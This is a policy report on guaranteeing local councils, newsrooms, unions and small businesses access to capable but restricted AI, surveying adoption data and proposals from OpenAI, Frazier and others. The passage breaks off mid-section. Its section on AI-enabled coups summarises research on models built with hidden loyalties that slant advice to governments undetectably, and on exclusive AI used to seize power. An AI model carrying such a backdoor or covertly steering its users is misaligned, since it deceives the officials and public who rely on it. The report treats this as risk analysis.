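# Universal access to strong but bounded AI systems for local government, media, unions and small businesses

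## What is proposed and who has access now

Universal access to strong but bounded AI is a proposal to guarantee local governments, news organisations, unions and small businesses affordable access to capable AI systems. The most dangerous systems, or the most dangerous abilities of otherwise public systems, would stay closed to general users. Several authors have developed versions of the idea independently. This report calls the four groups "small institutions". Some, such as city councils and national unions, can employ thousands of people, but all four regularly deal with organisations that have much more money to spend on AI.

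Suppose a town council must decide whether to rezone farmland for 400 homes. The developer's law firm uses AI agents to read twenty years of the council's zoning decisions, find those that contradict each other, and draft an appeal before the council votes. The council has a clerk, a planner who works three days a week, and an outside attorney who bills by the hour. The proposal would also give it a capable model, though not one that could break into the law firm's computers, and enough use of it to go through the same decisions, test the developer's traffic study and draft replies.

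### The basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from its parameters, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts by training the program on text, images and code. A frontier model is one whose general ability is at or near the highest that exists at the time, so the models that qualify change over time. *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (Axios, July 2026) put OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable at the top. Both companies have released stronger models since.

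Companies measure the use of models in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A question to a chatbot and its answer might take 1,500 of them. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps, such as opening files, searching, running calculations, and writing and revising a draft. Every step uses tokens, and an agent working through the council's old zoning decisions could easily use five million. At, say, $10 per million tokens, the chat costs a cent and a half and the agent's job costs $50. That is cheap compared with an hour of a lawyer's time, but running such jobs all day, as the developer's law firm does, gets expensive.

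Most people use AI models by sending text to a company's data centre, where the model runs and returns an answer. The company sets the price and the safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with listed harmful tasks. It can also change or withdraw the model. Axios reported that Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026 under US export controls, and customers could do nothing about it. A council that buys planning software with built-in AI is usually in the same position indirectly. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) explains that application developers mostly build on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and pay those companies for access.

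The alternative is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Confidential files then stay in the building, and no supplier can switch the model off. OpenAI released its first GPT model in much this way in 2018. Tulane University's *AI's Widening Digital Divide* gives a first-hand account of following a footnote to a public online folder of code that anyone with the right skills could run at home. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 need far more than a home computer. Somebody also has to maintain the machine, and a user with some skill can remove the model's safeguards.

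### What small institutions do, and what they lack

Much of a council's work is reading planning applications, contractors' bids, grant rules and letters from residents, and AI could help with most of it. But small councils are short of lawyers and technical staff, and they hold personal records that a clerk cannot simply paste into a chatbot. Newsrooms could use a model to search leaked files, transcribe meetings or check a budget against last year's. They lack money, and typing a question into somebody else's server may be enough to expose a source, a risk the other groups mostly don't face. Unions compare contracts, read employers' accounts and prepare grievances, but their staff tend to be organisers and negotiators, and the employer has the payroll data.

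The stock example for small firms comes from the legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*. Maria, an invented taqueria owner in Laredo, Texas, has a phone and a free chatbot that times out after five exchanges. Her landlord's attorney has used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer has used it to deny a claim, and her largest competitor has used it to cut supply costs and undercut her prices. Frazier supports the legal part of the example with two findings. Access to representation in removal proceedings lowers the likelihood of removal by 35 percentage points, and law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. These findings apply only loosely to Maria's case, because neither measures what happens when a tenant goes to court with a chatbot. In US law "removal proceedings"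 are deportation cases, not evictions, and the second finding concerns written answers that other professors graded.

In surveys, small firms often say they lack something other than money. Among Irish small firms that do not use AI, 31% blame a lack of technical expertise, according to The Irish Times' *Fewer than one in five small firms have built AI into their business models* (2026). Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has found that the barriers firms name most often are difficulty identifying a use, cost, and a lack of expertise. In its June 2026 survey, cost had held back between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on size, while 41% of those with ten or more staff reported no barrier. Free tokens would help the firms that cite cost, but would do little for owners who cannot think of a use for AI.

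### Universal, strong, bounded

The name of the proposal packs together three claims that people can accept or reject separately.

Proposals for universal access differ in who is entitled to it. Frazier would give every American a monthly allowance of tokens. A guarantee for small institutions would go to organisations instead, and somebody would have to decide which ones qualify, such as whether a one-person newsletter is a newsroom and whether the limit for a small business is 10, 50 or 250 employees. Those organisations can also be opponents. A landlord's two-lawyer firm and the taqueria it faces in a dispute are both small businesses, and a town council is an employer that bargains with a union. A universal guarantee would equip both sides, but it could narrow the gap between all of them and organisations with very large budgets. The British writer O'Malley makes a plainer moral argument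 in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026). After running out of tokens, O'Malley concluded that computing power for AI is becoming something people need and that the left should take up its distribution as a cause.

"Strong" concerns the access floor, the guaranteed minimum of AI use that an institution gets whatever its budget. The floor has to specify both the quality of the model and the amount of use. Five million tokens of a model that misreads tables are no use to the council's planner, and an excellent model that cuts off after five exchanges is not much better. Both requirements also need updating over time, because an allowance that covers a month of chatting may cover only one afternoon of an agent's work, and a model that was near the frontier in spring may be well behind it by winter. Prices per token tend to fall, but Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US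 Federal Communications Commission, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access.

"Bounded" means that a developer or a government withholds some models or abilities from general users. These form a restricted tier, open only to vetted users, governments or the developer's own staff. Axios reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was already keeping Mythos, a more powerful sibling of Fable, for a small number of trusted organisations, and that OpenAI had first released Sol as a preview for selected partners. Small institutions are clearly better off if developers withhold only certain abilities, such as breaking into computers, rather than whole models, provided the safeguards hold. The town council could then use a frontier model for every task it actually has, whereas withholding whole models would leave it with a weaker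 one for all its work, including zoning.

### Access in late 2026

By the start of December 2026, 25.0% of US business establishments were using AI, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports these figures, which Goldman Sachs drew from a Census Bureau survey. Actual use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau changed its question that month from AI use "in producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function.

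AI use varies widely by sector. The share of firms using it is above 60% in computing and publishing, but US statistics count software companies as publishers, so this figure is weak evidence of AI use at local newspapers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use in early May at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, when the national figure was 19.8%. Firm size adds to these differences. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, puts use at 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Nationally, 18% of firms were using AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most of this use was still narrow, with 57% of adopters using AI in three or fewer business functions.

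Larger firms lead in the official figures on both sides of the Atlantic:

| | Small firms using AI | Large firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, to May 2026 | under 20% (up to 4 employees) | 37% (250 or more) |
| United Kingdom, June 2026 | 28% (up to 9 employees) | 49% (250 or more) |
| European Union, 2024 | 11% | 41% |

The American row is from the U.S. Census Bureau and the British one from the ONS. The European row, the oldest of the three, is from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, as reported in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*. In the United States the gap between large and small firms seems to be growing. Between December 2025 and May 2026 use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and showed no significant change among smaller ones. Poleg's chart of the same survey in *AI adoption by firm size* shows that by August about a fifth of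 the smallest firms and over a third of the largest were using AI. In December Lichtenberg still reported slowing growth among establishments with fewer than ten people. In Britain, though, 17% of the smallest firms that have adopted AI say they use it extensively, against 9% of the largest. Large firms were also more likely to tell the ONS that they did not know, so this difference may not mean much yet.

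AI use varies by place at least as much as by firm size. Across the EU, 20% of firms with ten or more staff used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The Brussels Times article *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports national shares ranging from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. In Britain, OpenAI has pointed to gaps between regions and between firms of different sizes, in a survey that ITPro covered in *OpenAI says AI tools are paying dividends for small businesses*. The OpenAI executive who drew attention to the gaps runs sales for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and presumably has a commercial interest in filling them. Frazier, citing the Washington Post, says that disadvantaged regions of the United States have lagged behind affluent ones.

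Estimates of how many small firms use AI vary widely between surveys. Intuit, which sells accounting software to small businesses, found that 88% of those it surveyed in Britain use AI regularly, according to Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026). The support network Enterprise Nation surveyed 1,320 micro and small firms and put the figure at 21%, with 6% having built AI into daily work across the business. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that cost, skills and trust held the rest back. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The ONS partly attributes such differences to the wording of questions,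 since asking whether a firm uses any AI anywhere produces a higher figure than asking about particular workers or functions. Staff also use AI without the firm counting it. In Britain 55% of employed people say they use it for work or education, while 35% of firms with ten or more staff report using it. Official surveys are the safer guide to who has been left out, because they sample the whole economy and are run by bodies with no product to sell. But they cover only businesses, so they exclude councils, and they give no separate figures for newsrooms or unions.

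The phrase "uses AI" also covers everything from a free chatbot to a fleet of agents. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers in mid-2026, according to OpenAI figures reported by Axios, so roughly one user in eighteen paid. *Is There an AI Divide?* (2026), from the telecoms blog POTs and PANs, reports that only about 3% of US households pay for an AI subscription. The ONS found that British firms in retail, manufacturing, hotels and catering most commonly get their AI from free software, while professional and technical firms are more likely to buy it.

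Other companies have the opposite problem of using too much AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. A five-person council office that spent this maximum would pay $90,000 a year, more than a planner's salary in many towns. A vice president at Nvidia, which sells AI chips, told Axios that computing now costs the executive's team far more than its employees do. Microsoft, which sells agents, estimates that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use them, and Frazier cites this figure as a sign of who will get tokens first.

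Both Frazier and Axios compare this with rural electrification. In 1930 nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity but only about 10% of farms did, because private utilities saw no profit in connecting farms, and it took federal loans to close the gap. The comparison fits the suppliers' motive, since a company has little reason to court customers who spend almost nothing. It fits the obstacle less well, because a farm without a power line could not buy grid electricity at any price, whereas nearly every council and corner shop with an internet connection can use a free chatbot. Free access does not include the amount of use that agents require, the strongest models, or a colleague who knows what to do with either.

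Those who want to change this fall into roughly three groups. The first would guarantee everyone a minimum level of access and keep a restricted tier above it. OpenAI, which would be one of the sellers, promotes a version of this under the name "Right to AI". The second group thinks a minimum is too little for watchdogs such as newsrooms, whose job is to check the powerful, and would give them the strongest systems that exist. The third distrusts any guarantee that depends on the goodwill of AI companies and prefers public AI, meaning models or computing services that a public or non-profit body owns or governs for general use. The groups disagree on five questions: where the upper limit lies and whether anyone can keep it there, whether a weaker system is enough against an opponent with a stronger one, whether access actually helps these institutions, whether it endangers everybody else,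 and who would deliver it and pay for it.

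## The case for a guaranteed minimum below a restricted top

The case for combining an access floor with a restricted tier comes in pieces from several authors. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People and organisations increasingly need AI to take part in markets, courts and politics on reasonable terms.
2. Left alone, the market will supply AI unequally, because what users get depends on what they can pay.
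3. Some AI systems, or some of their abilities, are too dangerous to release to everyone.
4. A system below that upper limit is good enough to take part with.
5. Therefore governments should guarantee everyone a useful level of AI and restrict only the top.

The argument also assumes that lack of money should not keep anyone out of a court or a market, and few people in this debate would disagree. The fourth premise, which is easy to overlook, is that people can compete in courts and markets without a model too dangerous for general release. The conclusion fails without this premise. If winning a city contract did require such a model, a small builder with a guaranteed but weaker one would lose the contract anyway, and the government would have to accept that or release the dangerous model.

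### From universal basic compute to a "Right to AI"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that the future might hold "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would receive a share of an AI company's compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, rather than cash. Frazier describes this as giving every citizen a monthly slice of GPT-7, a model OpenAI has not released.

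Unlike a fixed number of tokens, a share grows whenever total capacity grows. If OpenAI doubled the number of chips in its data centres, every slice would double too, without a legislature having to vote for a bigger allowance. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* extends the idea to organisations by saying that every business and country, as well as every individual, needs its "own slice of compute". The company offers the free tier of ChatGPT as part of the answer, but this is a much weaker promise than a share because OpenAI decides how much the free tier contains and can cut it at any time.

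OpenAI's "Right to AI" has a clearer upper limit. Writing as the company's head of policy, Lehane (2025) argued in *To get AI right, it should be a right* that everyone should have a strong baseline of AI, as they should have electricity or clean water. The baseline consists of useful, free tools and excludes "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". Lehane also wanted the baseline to keep improving and users to be able to take their data and preferences to another provider. Councils appear here mainly as customers, because Lehane urged local, state and federal agencies to adopt AI.

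Among published sources, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) comes closest to stating the whole proposal. The thirteen-page document, released in April, offers ideas for a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. The proposal appears in one of its three guiding principles, which Gardels reprints in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI concedes that "some systems may need to be controlled for safety", but argues that people's chance to take part in an economy built on AI "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". It says people instead need AI that is useful and affordable, protects their privacy and gives them more agency. Critics saw the document's ideas as cover for avoiding regulation, according to Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

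OpenAI's principle ends by saying that AI has to bring everyone "real influence at work, in markets, and through democratic processes" if a few are not to end up with most of the wealth and control. Influence is a harder test than usefulness because it depends partly on what the other side has. A union's analysis of a pay offer carries less weight if the employer's system can find the flaw in it within minutes. A merely useful model therefore can't meet this test, at least for anyone with a better-equipped opponent.

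For the floor, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes that governments treat access to AI as essential infrastructure by making it affordable and widely available and training people to use it. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that governments might also subsidise it. At the top, OpenAI expects that "a narrow set of highly capable models" will need audits before and after release because they pose national security risks. An audit is milder than a restricted tier, since a model that passes can be sold to everybody.

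A university librarian's essay, *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, describes the resulting settlement as narrow controls at the top with universal access to ordinary AI. According to the librarian, the "Right to AI" section names workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and underserved communities. The librarian thinks libraries get a role in distributing AI but none in governing it. Of the four kinds of institution this report covers, only small businesses are on that list. Unions might still benefit through their members, but a local newspaper would have to qualify as a small business, and a town council has no obvious place.

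OpenAI called its April ideas "early and exploratory", and its later statements proposed a higher minimum level of access. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) still aimed for affordable access to "useful AI", but added programmes to give small businesses tools, technical support and hands-on training, and regional AI hubs that would include labour organisations. Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that everyone should be able to use AI "as much as they need". They listed a personal AGI for everyone on Earth as one of the company's three main goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

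OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (September 2026), written for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, warned that AI could compound incumbents' advantages if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents. It asked governments to ensure that small businesses, schools and public institutions have access to capable models and enough usage of them. This is hard to reconcile with the April principle, unless even the most capable agents on sale don't count among "the most powerful models". That may be what OpenAI means, since a developer can keep its strongest model off the market. But the guaranteed minimum would then be close to the frontier and expensive to provide, and much of the money would go to companies like OpenAI.

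### Versions from outside OpenAI

Frazier draws a similar conclusion from the courts. Large law firms are building their own AI models, while people who represent themselves often do not know whether they may use AI at all. As each side's AI starts to affect who wins, Frazier expects outcomes to follow AI budgets even more closely than they already follow legal budgets. The same would happen in business, because the biggest firms will pay millions for tokens even as prices rise, while small shops wait for costs to fall. Frazier calls the end state a "tokenocracy", in which justice, opportunity and self-government go to whoever can spend the most on AI.

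This is a good argument for helping tenants and small firms, but only part of it concerns tokens. A litigant who does not know whether the court allows AI needs a clear rule from the court, which would cost very little. Frazier's argument is stronger where the obstacle is money, as with Maria, the taqueria owner. O'Malley describes a real but much milder case of this. A $20 monthly plan eventually cuts users off for hours or even days, and the next plan up costs $100 for five times the use, so the amount of AI people can apply to a problem rises in proportion to what they can spend. O'Malley could just about afford the higher plan by giving up other subscriptions, but many people could not.

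Tom Wheeler's "token divide" is about unequal access to what Wheeler calls "intelligence itself", while Wheeler's other work has focused on the power of suppliers. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar model providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. They worry because providers also build, buy and invest in applications that compete with their customers' products. For example, if a start-up sells planning software to councils and runs it on a large provider's model, the provider could launch a rival tool and then slow the start-up's service or charge it more. A ban on such discrimination would help councils by keeping their suppliers in business, but it would not give councils any tokens, and a small town offered the same price as a bank could still be unable to pay it.

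Frazier disagrees with OpenAI most sharply over who controls the allocation. Frazier thinks Altman's universal basic compute deserves exploration but "misses the mark", because a single company with that much control could create a tokenocracy of a different sort. Frazier also rejects a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to distribute advanced AI by auction, which would not guarantee anyone access. Frazier would have Congress fund the allowance and let people spend it with any certified provider, so that Maria could choose a model the way she chooses a bank.

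Lehane also favours competition and easy switching, but names no public body that would set the minimum. If OpenAI halved its free tier, users under Lehane's version could only move to another company's free tier, if a better one existed, while under Frazier's they would keep the same public allowance and could use it with another company. The rule that Ramzanali and Wheeler propose would help only if the cut amounted to unjust discrimination, and a company that made the same cut for all its free users might well not be breaking it.

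### The argument from agency

Many plans for an economy transformed by AI focus on income. Gardels welcomes the public wealth fund proposed in OpenAI's April document because wealth may increasingly go to "those who own the robots" rather than to people who work. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

The argument from agency holds that such payments would not by themselves give people agency, meaning the practical ability to start something and carry it through. If AI does a growing share of the work, the people who control it will largely decide what gets built and researched. Everyone else could live comfortably on their dividends and choose among the results, but they would have little say in what was on offer. They would depend on the owners of the tools somewhat as a well-off tenant depends on a landlord. To prevent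 this, a society would have to spread the use of the tools as well as the money they earn.

OpenAI's proposed test of agency is whether a use of AI expands what people can "initiate, decide, create, or own", or mainly helps an institution monitor and control them. A warehouse worker who takes orders from an AI agent and a shop owner who uses agents to plan a second branch would both count as AI users in a survey, but only the shop owner gains much agency. By this test, a union might need AI more than its members do as individuals. If an employer uses AI to schedule every shift, a worker with a chatbot can complain about a single shift, while the union could use its own agents to check a year of schedules for unfair patterns, provided it can get the data.

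In an ordinary market, people with enough income could buy the tools without a guarantee. Cash also has the advantage that Maria could spend it on rent in a month when she needs no AI. But money may not be enough if suppliers run short of capacity, or if they or a government decide who may use a system at all. A customer who pays every month also remains exposed to changes in price and terms.

That last point also weakens the case for some versions of the floor. If renting AI from a dominant company leaves people dependent, they remain dependent when the rental is free. The argument from agency therefore supports Frazier's portable allowance better than a free tier, and it may support public AI or open-weight models better than either. However, people rely on banks and power companies without feeling powerless, usually because they can switch supplier or because a regulator limits what the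 supplier can do.

### Which premise does the most work

The claim that people need AI to take part in society is still mostly a forecast. About three quarters of American businesses operate without AI, and nobody has to use it to vote or to speak at a council meeting. Supporters reply that waiting for proof would repeat an old mistake. Manila Bulletin's *Make access to AI a human right* (2025) notes that people also survived without electricity and the internet, until both became necessary for full participation. This is a fair reason to prepare early, but it does not show how much AI anyone will need.

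Recent price cuts are evidence against the claim that the market will supply AI unequally. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported in October that token prices had fallen sharply within months. Asia Times' *Token inequality* (2026) acknowledges that email and broadband began as office privileges, then became cheap and spread to nearly everyone without any guarantee. It argues that AI is breaking this pattern and that companies are going back on the promise of their generous early free tiers. The article came out in April, before the price falls Phillips describes.

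Lower prices might not help much if people need far more tokens. If the price fell by 90%, the agent's $50 job on the council's zoning decisions would still cost $5, more than 300 times what a short chat cost before the cut. Users are moving quickly towards such jobs. OpenAI sampled users of Codex, its coding agent, and used a model to estimate how long a person would need for the work they requested. The share who asked for at least one job of more than eight hours rose from almost zero in December 2025 to over 25% in May 2026. These estimates don't measure whether the agent finished the work.

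If prices fall fast enough, a minimum set in tokens would guarantee something already plentiful. In *tokens too cheap to meter* (2026), the software developer jyn predicts that quality and access will soon limit AI use more than the number of tokens does. Jyn's claim that the price of machine intelligence drops by several orders of magnitude a year looks too strong. By jyn's own account, the energy efficiency of AI chips doubles only about every two years, so nearly all of the fall would have to come from better models and software. The prediction about quality could still be right if prices fall much more slowly.

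Differences in use also persist among organisations that pay for the same products. According to OpenAI, the top tenth of its business customers by AI use generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as the middle tenth in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI thinks the gap comes partly from training, connected tools and reorganised work. If so, guaranteeing tokens alone would leave much of the inequality in place.

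Few people in this debate deny that some systems are too dangerous for general release, although they disagree about which ones. The case therefore depends mainly on the claim that a system below the top is enough. For many tasks it clearly is. A model that explains a lease correctly is just as useful to Maria if her landlord has a better one, and a council can summarise residents' letters without the strongest system. The claim is much weaker for lawsuits, pay negotiations and bidding contests, where the result depends on how the two sides compare. Some researchers call the resulting differences in power "agentic inequality". OpenAI asserts that participation does not depend on the most powerful models, but gives no evidence for this in the April principle.

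### People or institutions

Most versions of the argument refer to "everyone", "every citizen" or "every American", so they may not support a floor for organisations. Rights normally belong to people. A company with 200 employees may deserve help, but a right to flourish would be a weak reason for giving it.

One way to extend individual allowances to institutions is to let people pool them. Members could lend theirs to a union, and readers could lend theirs to a newspaper. No official would then have to decide what counts as a newsroom, but access would be uneven. A union with 2,000 willing members would have plenty of tokens, while a newsroom that relied on its three reporters would have only three allowances, even if 40,000 people read its work. Pooling also requires allowances to be transferable, so a large landlord could offer to buy them from tenants who are short of cash. A ban on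 transfers would prevent this, but it would also prevent members from lending their allowances to a union.

A better argument for an institutional floor is that these organisations do work that individuals cannot easily do themselves. A resident with a chatbot can read the town budget, but is unlikely to follow its spending for ten years, request the missing records and publish the result. Manila Bulletin makes a related point in asking for sustained funding so that researchers and civil society can "hold power to account". A council also needs its own contract with suitable privacy terms, however generous its clerk's private allowance, because the clerk should not put residents' tax records into a personal account.

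Unlike a personal right, this justification depends on results. The public has a reason to pay for a newspaper's AI if it helps the paper uncover more wrongdoing, but a much weaker one if it only helps the paper produce more articles at lower cost. The case for small businesses rests mainly on fair competition, since most of the benefit goes to their owners and customers.

### Electricity and the internet

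Nearly everyone who wants a guaranteed minimum favours the comparison with electricity. Altman and Pachocki use it to argue that most benefits come later, once people find uses that nobody planned. But a farm that joined the grid received much the same current as a city house, and its connection did not become obsolete within a year. Lehane also compares AI to clean water, which has a standard that people can meet and then maintain. AI has no such standard yet, so a guarantee would need to cover regular upgrades as well as initial access.

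The comparison with electricity is weaker still because people can use AI against each other. A better AI system in the hands of an opposing lawyer can leave a tenant worse off than before, whereas a household lost nothing when its neighbour bought a brighter lamp. Factories bought far more electricity than households did, but the government did not reserve a more capable kind for approved users, as has been proposed for AI.

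Internet access is a closer match because its minimum standard has risen. US regulators raised the download speed that counts as broadband from 25 megabits per second in 2015 to 100 in 2024. This was fairly easy because speed is a single number that anyone can measure. A minimum for AI would be harder to set because a model's quality varies by task, and one that writes good letters may be poor at reading a balance sheet.

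Before 1996, US law treated telephones, broadcasting and cable as separate categories, each with its own rules, as Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* recounts. Digital technology then turned all three into data that could travel over the same networks, and the categories stopped making sense. A law that promised every council five million tokens a month could become outdated in the same way if developers change how they measure or sell AI. It would be safer to tie the guaranteed minimum to the best model on general sale, for example by requiring that the guaranteed model be no more than six months behind it, and to base the amount on the jobs a council needs to finish.

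## The case for giving watchdog institutions the strongest systems

A model six months behind the frontier is good enough for reading grant rules, but it may not be for a reporter investigating a government that already has a more advanced one. Some researchers therefore think that a guaranteed minimum with an upper limit leaves the most important gap open. The public would get decent AI, but the leaders of AI companies and governments would keep something better, and the institutions that are supposed to check those leaders would have only the public version.

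These researchers want watchdogs such as legislatures, auditors, courts and investigative journalists to have the strongest existing AI systems. Most of them came to this view by thinking about coups, which limits how far their arguments apply to small institutions such as town councils.

### How exclusive access could help a small group take power

The most detailed version of this case is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI. The paper is about systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. At the time, the authors thought AI would have to become far more capable before it could help much with a coup.

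They argue that powerful abilities are less dangerous when rivals have them too, because a small group would find it hard to take over a country if others could use the same abilities to stop it. But they expect fewer organisations to build frontier models as costs rise, as the leading developer pulls ahead by using AI to do AI research, or as a government merges the projects for security. They also expect fewer people inside each organisation to use its best model. In 2025 employees could try new models months before the public, but a company whose AI does its research needs few employees with access. A chief executive or head of state could then keep the strongest version and demand to use it without monitoring. Companies did not have to disclose at the time what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not know how far behind they were.

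A group with such a lead could hack the autonomous weapons an army already uses, or design new ones without engineers who might raise the alarm. It could also win elections with targeted propaganda and find loopholes in constitutional safeguards. It would not need to outgun a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces chose not to intervene.

The part of the paper most relevant to watchdogs is about detection. Suppose a chief executive has AI engineers build a hidden loyalty into a model that the company sells to the government. An auditor will probably search for it with AI tools, and if those tools are much weaker than the company's, the auditor may find nothing. Hadshar gives a fictional example in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. A company's AI systems subtly slant their advice to a government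 council, and less advanced models cannot detect the traces.

The length of the delay therefore matters. Six months may be tolerable while models improve steadily, but the Forethought paper argues that once AI speeds up its own development, a delay of months could mean an enormous difference in ability. The paper's evidence, drawn from scenarios, industry trends and the history of ordinary coups, makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

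### Who would get access

Forethought does not propose to give everyone everything. It thinks developers can safely make most abilities public, and that they should share the dangerous ones with several independent parties so that no single person or group has them alone. The list of recipients depends on the ability:

| Ability | Who would have access under Forethought's proposal |
|---|---|
| Military research | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
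| Hacking and cyber defence | People securing critical systems first, especially at AI developers and in the military, then others |
| AI research | Developers' employees, auditors, and evaluators such as AI safety institutes |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public if possible; otherwise a long list of trusted parties |

The long list includes a developer's board and many of its employees, auditors, regulators, members of the executive and legislature from more than one party, and officials from trusted foreign governments and international organisations. Journalists, civil society groups and academics come last, and only in an appendix. The shorter list in the main text omits them, although the authors separately want developers to share information about their models with journalists "where possible".

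None of these lists names unions, local governments or small businesses. A national union could probably qualify as a civil society group. A town council would find it harder, because the lists seem to be written with national officials in mind.

Those who qualify would get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. The paper also warns that sharing a model may not be enough if a few people control most of the computing power needed to get the best results from it. A newsroom with the president's model but a hundredth of the tokens could still lose any contest that depends on searching more documents or testing more ideas.

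The last row of the table matters most to small institutions because it covers the work of lawyers, civil servants, lobbyists and policy researchers, which is roughly what a council, union or newsroom would use AI for. The authors think that making these abilities public is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and would mostly do good. So for everyday work they want something more generous than an access floor, and their list of trusted parties matters only if a developer or government withholds these abilities.

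### People who can refuse, and people who can understand

Hadshar applied the argument to slower and less violent changes in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon today needs many people to cooperate. Amazon employs about 1.5 million, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Soldiers can refuse an order, officials can leak it, and workers can strike. If AI does all this work, leaders no longer need anyone's consent.

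This is a serious problem for unions, and better access to AI would solve only part of it. A union with the strongest model could write better proposals and find more flaws in the employer's accounts. But its main source of power is its members' ability to stop work, which gives it little leverage if the employer can operate without them.

Hadshar also worries that society may lose track of what is going on. Events could move too fast for people to follow, and powerful groups could deliberately create confusion while using better AI to understand the situation themselves. Qureshi was sceptical, citing a study from a few years earlier that found most people still got their news from mainstream sources and were harder to persuade of falsehoods than many had feared. Hadshar agreed that things might turn out fine, since AI will also make fact-checking cheaper. But she expects the best models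 to be "proprietary or state-owned", and is particularly concerned about how journalists and supreme courts will get information in ten or twenty years.

She therefore proposes that the legislature and the judiciary should have excellent AI, so that the executive is not the only branch with it, and that investigative journalists should have the best models. She also wants publicly available tools that help courts and civil society make sense of events, and suggests AI for fact-checking and forecasting. Such tools may not need a restricted model. For example, a program that matched a council's contracts with the owners of the winning companies could run on a publicly available model. A two-person newsroom with no time to learn how to use a stronger model might get more from that program than from access to the stronger model.

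Hadshar was less confident about specific measures than about the general aims. She also said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its late-2025 level. AI has improved a lot since then, so that reassurance no longer applies.

### Public watchdogs without a right of access

Events in 2026 have shown how easily a public body can lose access. The US export order that took Fable offline in June also shut down versions of Mythos, but some early testers kept their preview, including the network equipment maker Cisco and the security firm Dragos. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off. In September, Anthropic reportedly left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to Kelly (2026) in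 *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A regional newspaper has little chance of reliable access if government agencies with technical staff can't count on it.

Legislators have also struggled to keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a House committee on advanced cyber models in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). After one such briefing, Representative Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, criticises the administration and Anthropic for negotiating an end to the June restrictions outside public view. The senators accepted that the security concerns might be real but, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), wanted to know what standards and legal powers the administration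 was using. Congress would need those answers even if it had the best model, because a model cannot analyse rules that the government keeps secret.

### Safety through finding errors

Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, makes a separate argument for openness at the frontier, based on how science works. He is spending $100 million of his own money on open AI research through the Laude Institute, according to Heath (2026) in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*. His businesses could also benefit if no small group of rivals controlled the best models.

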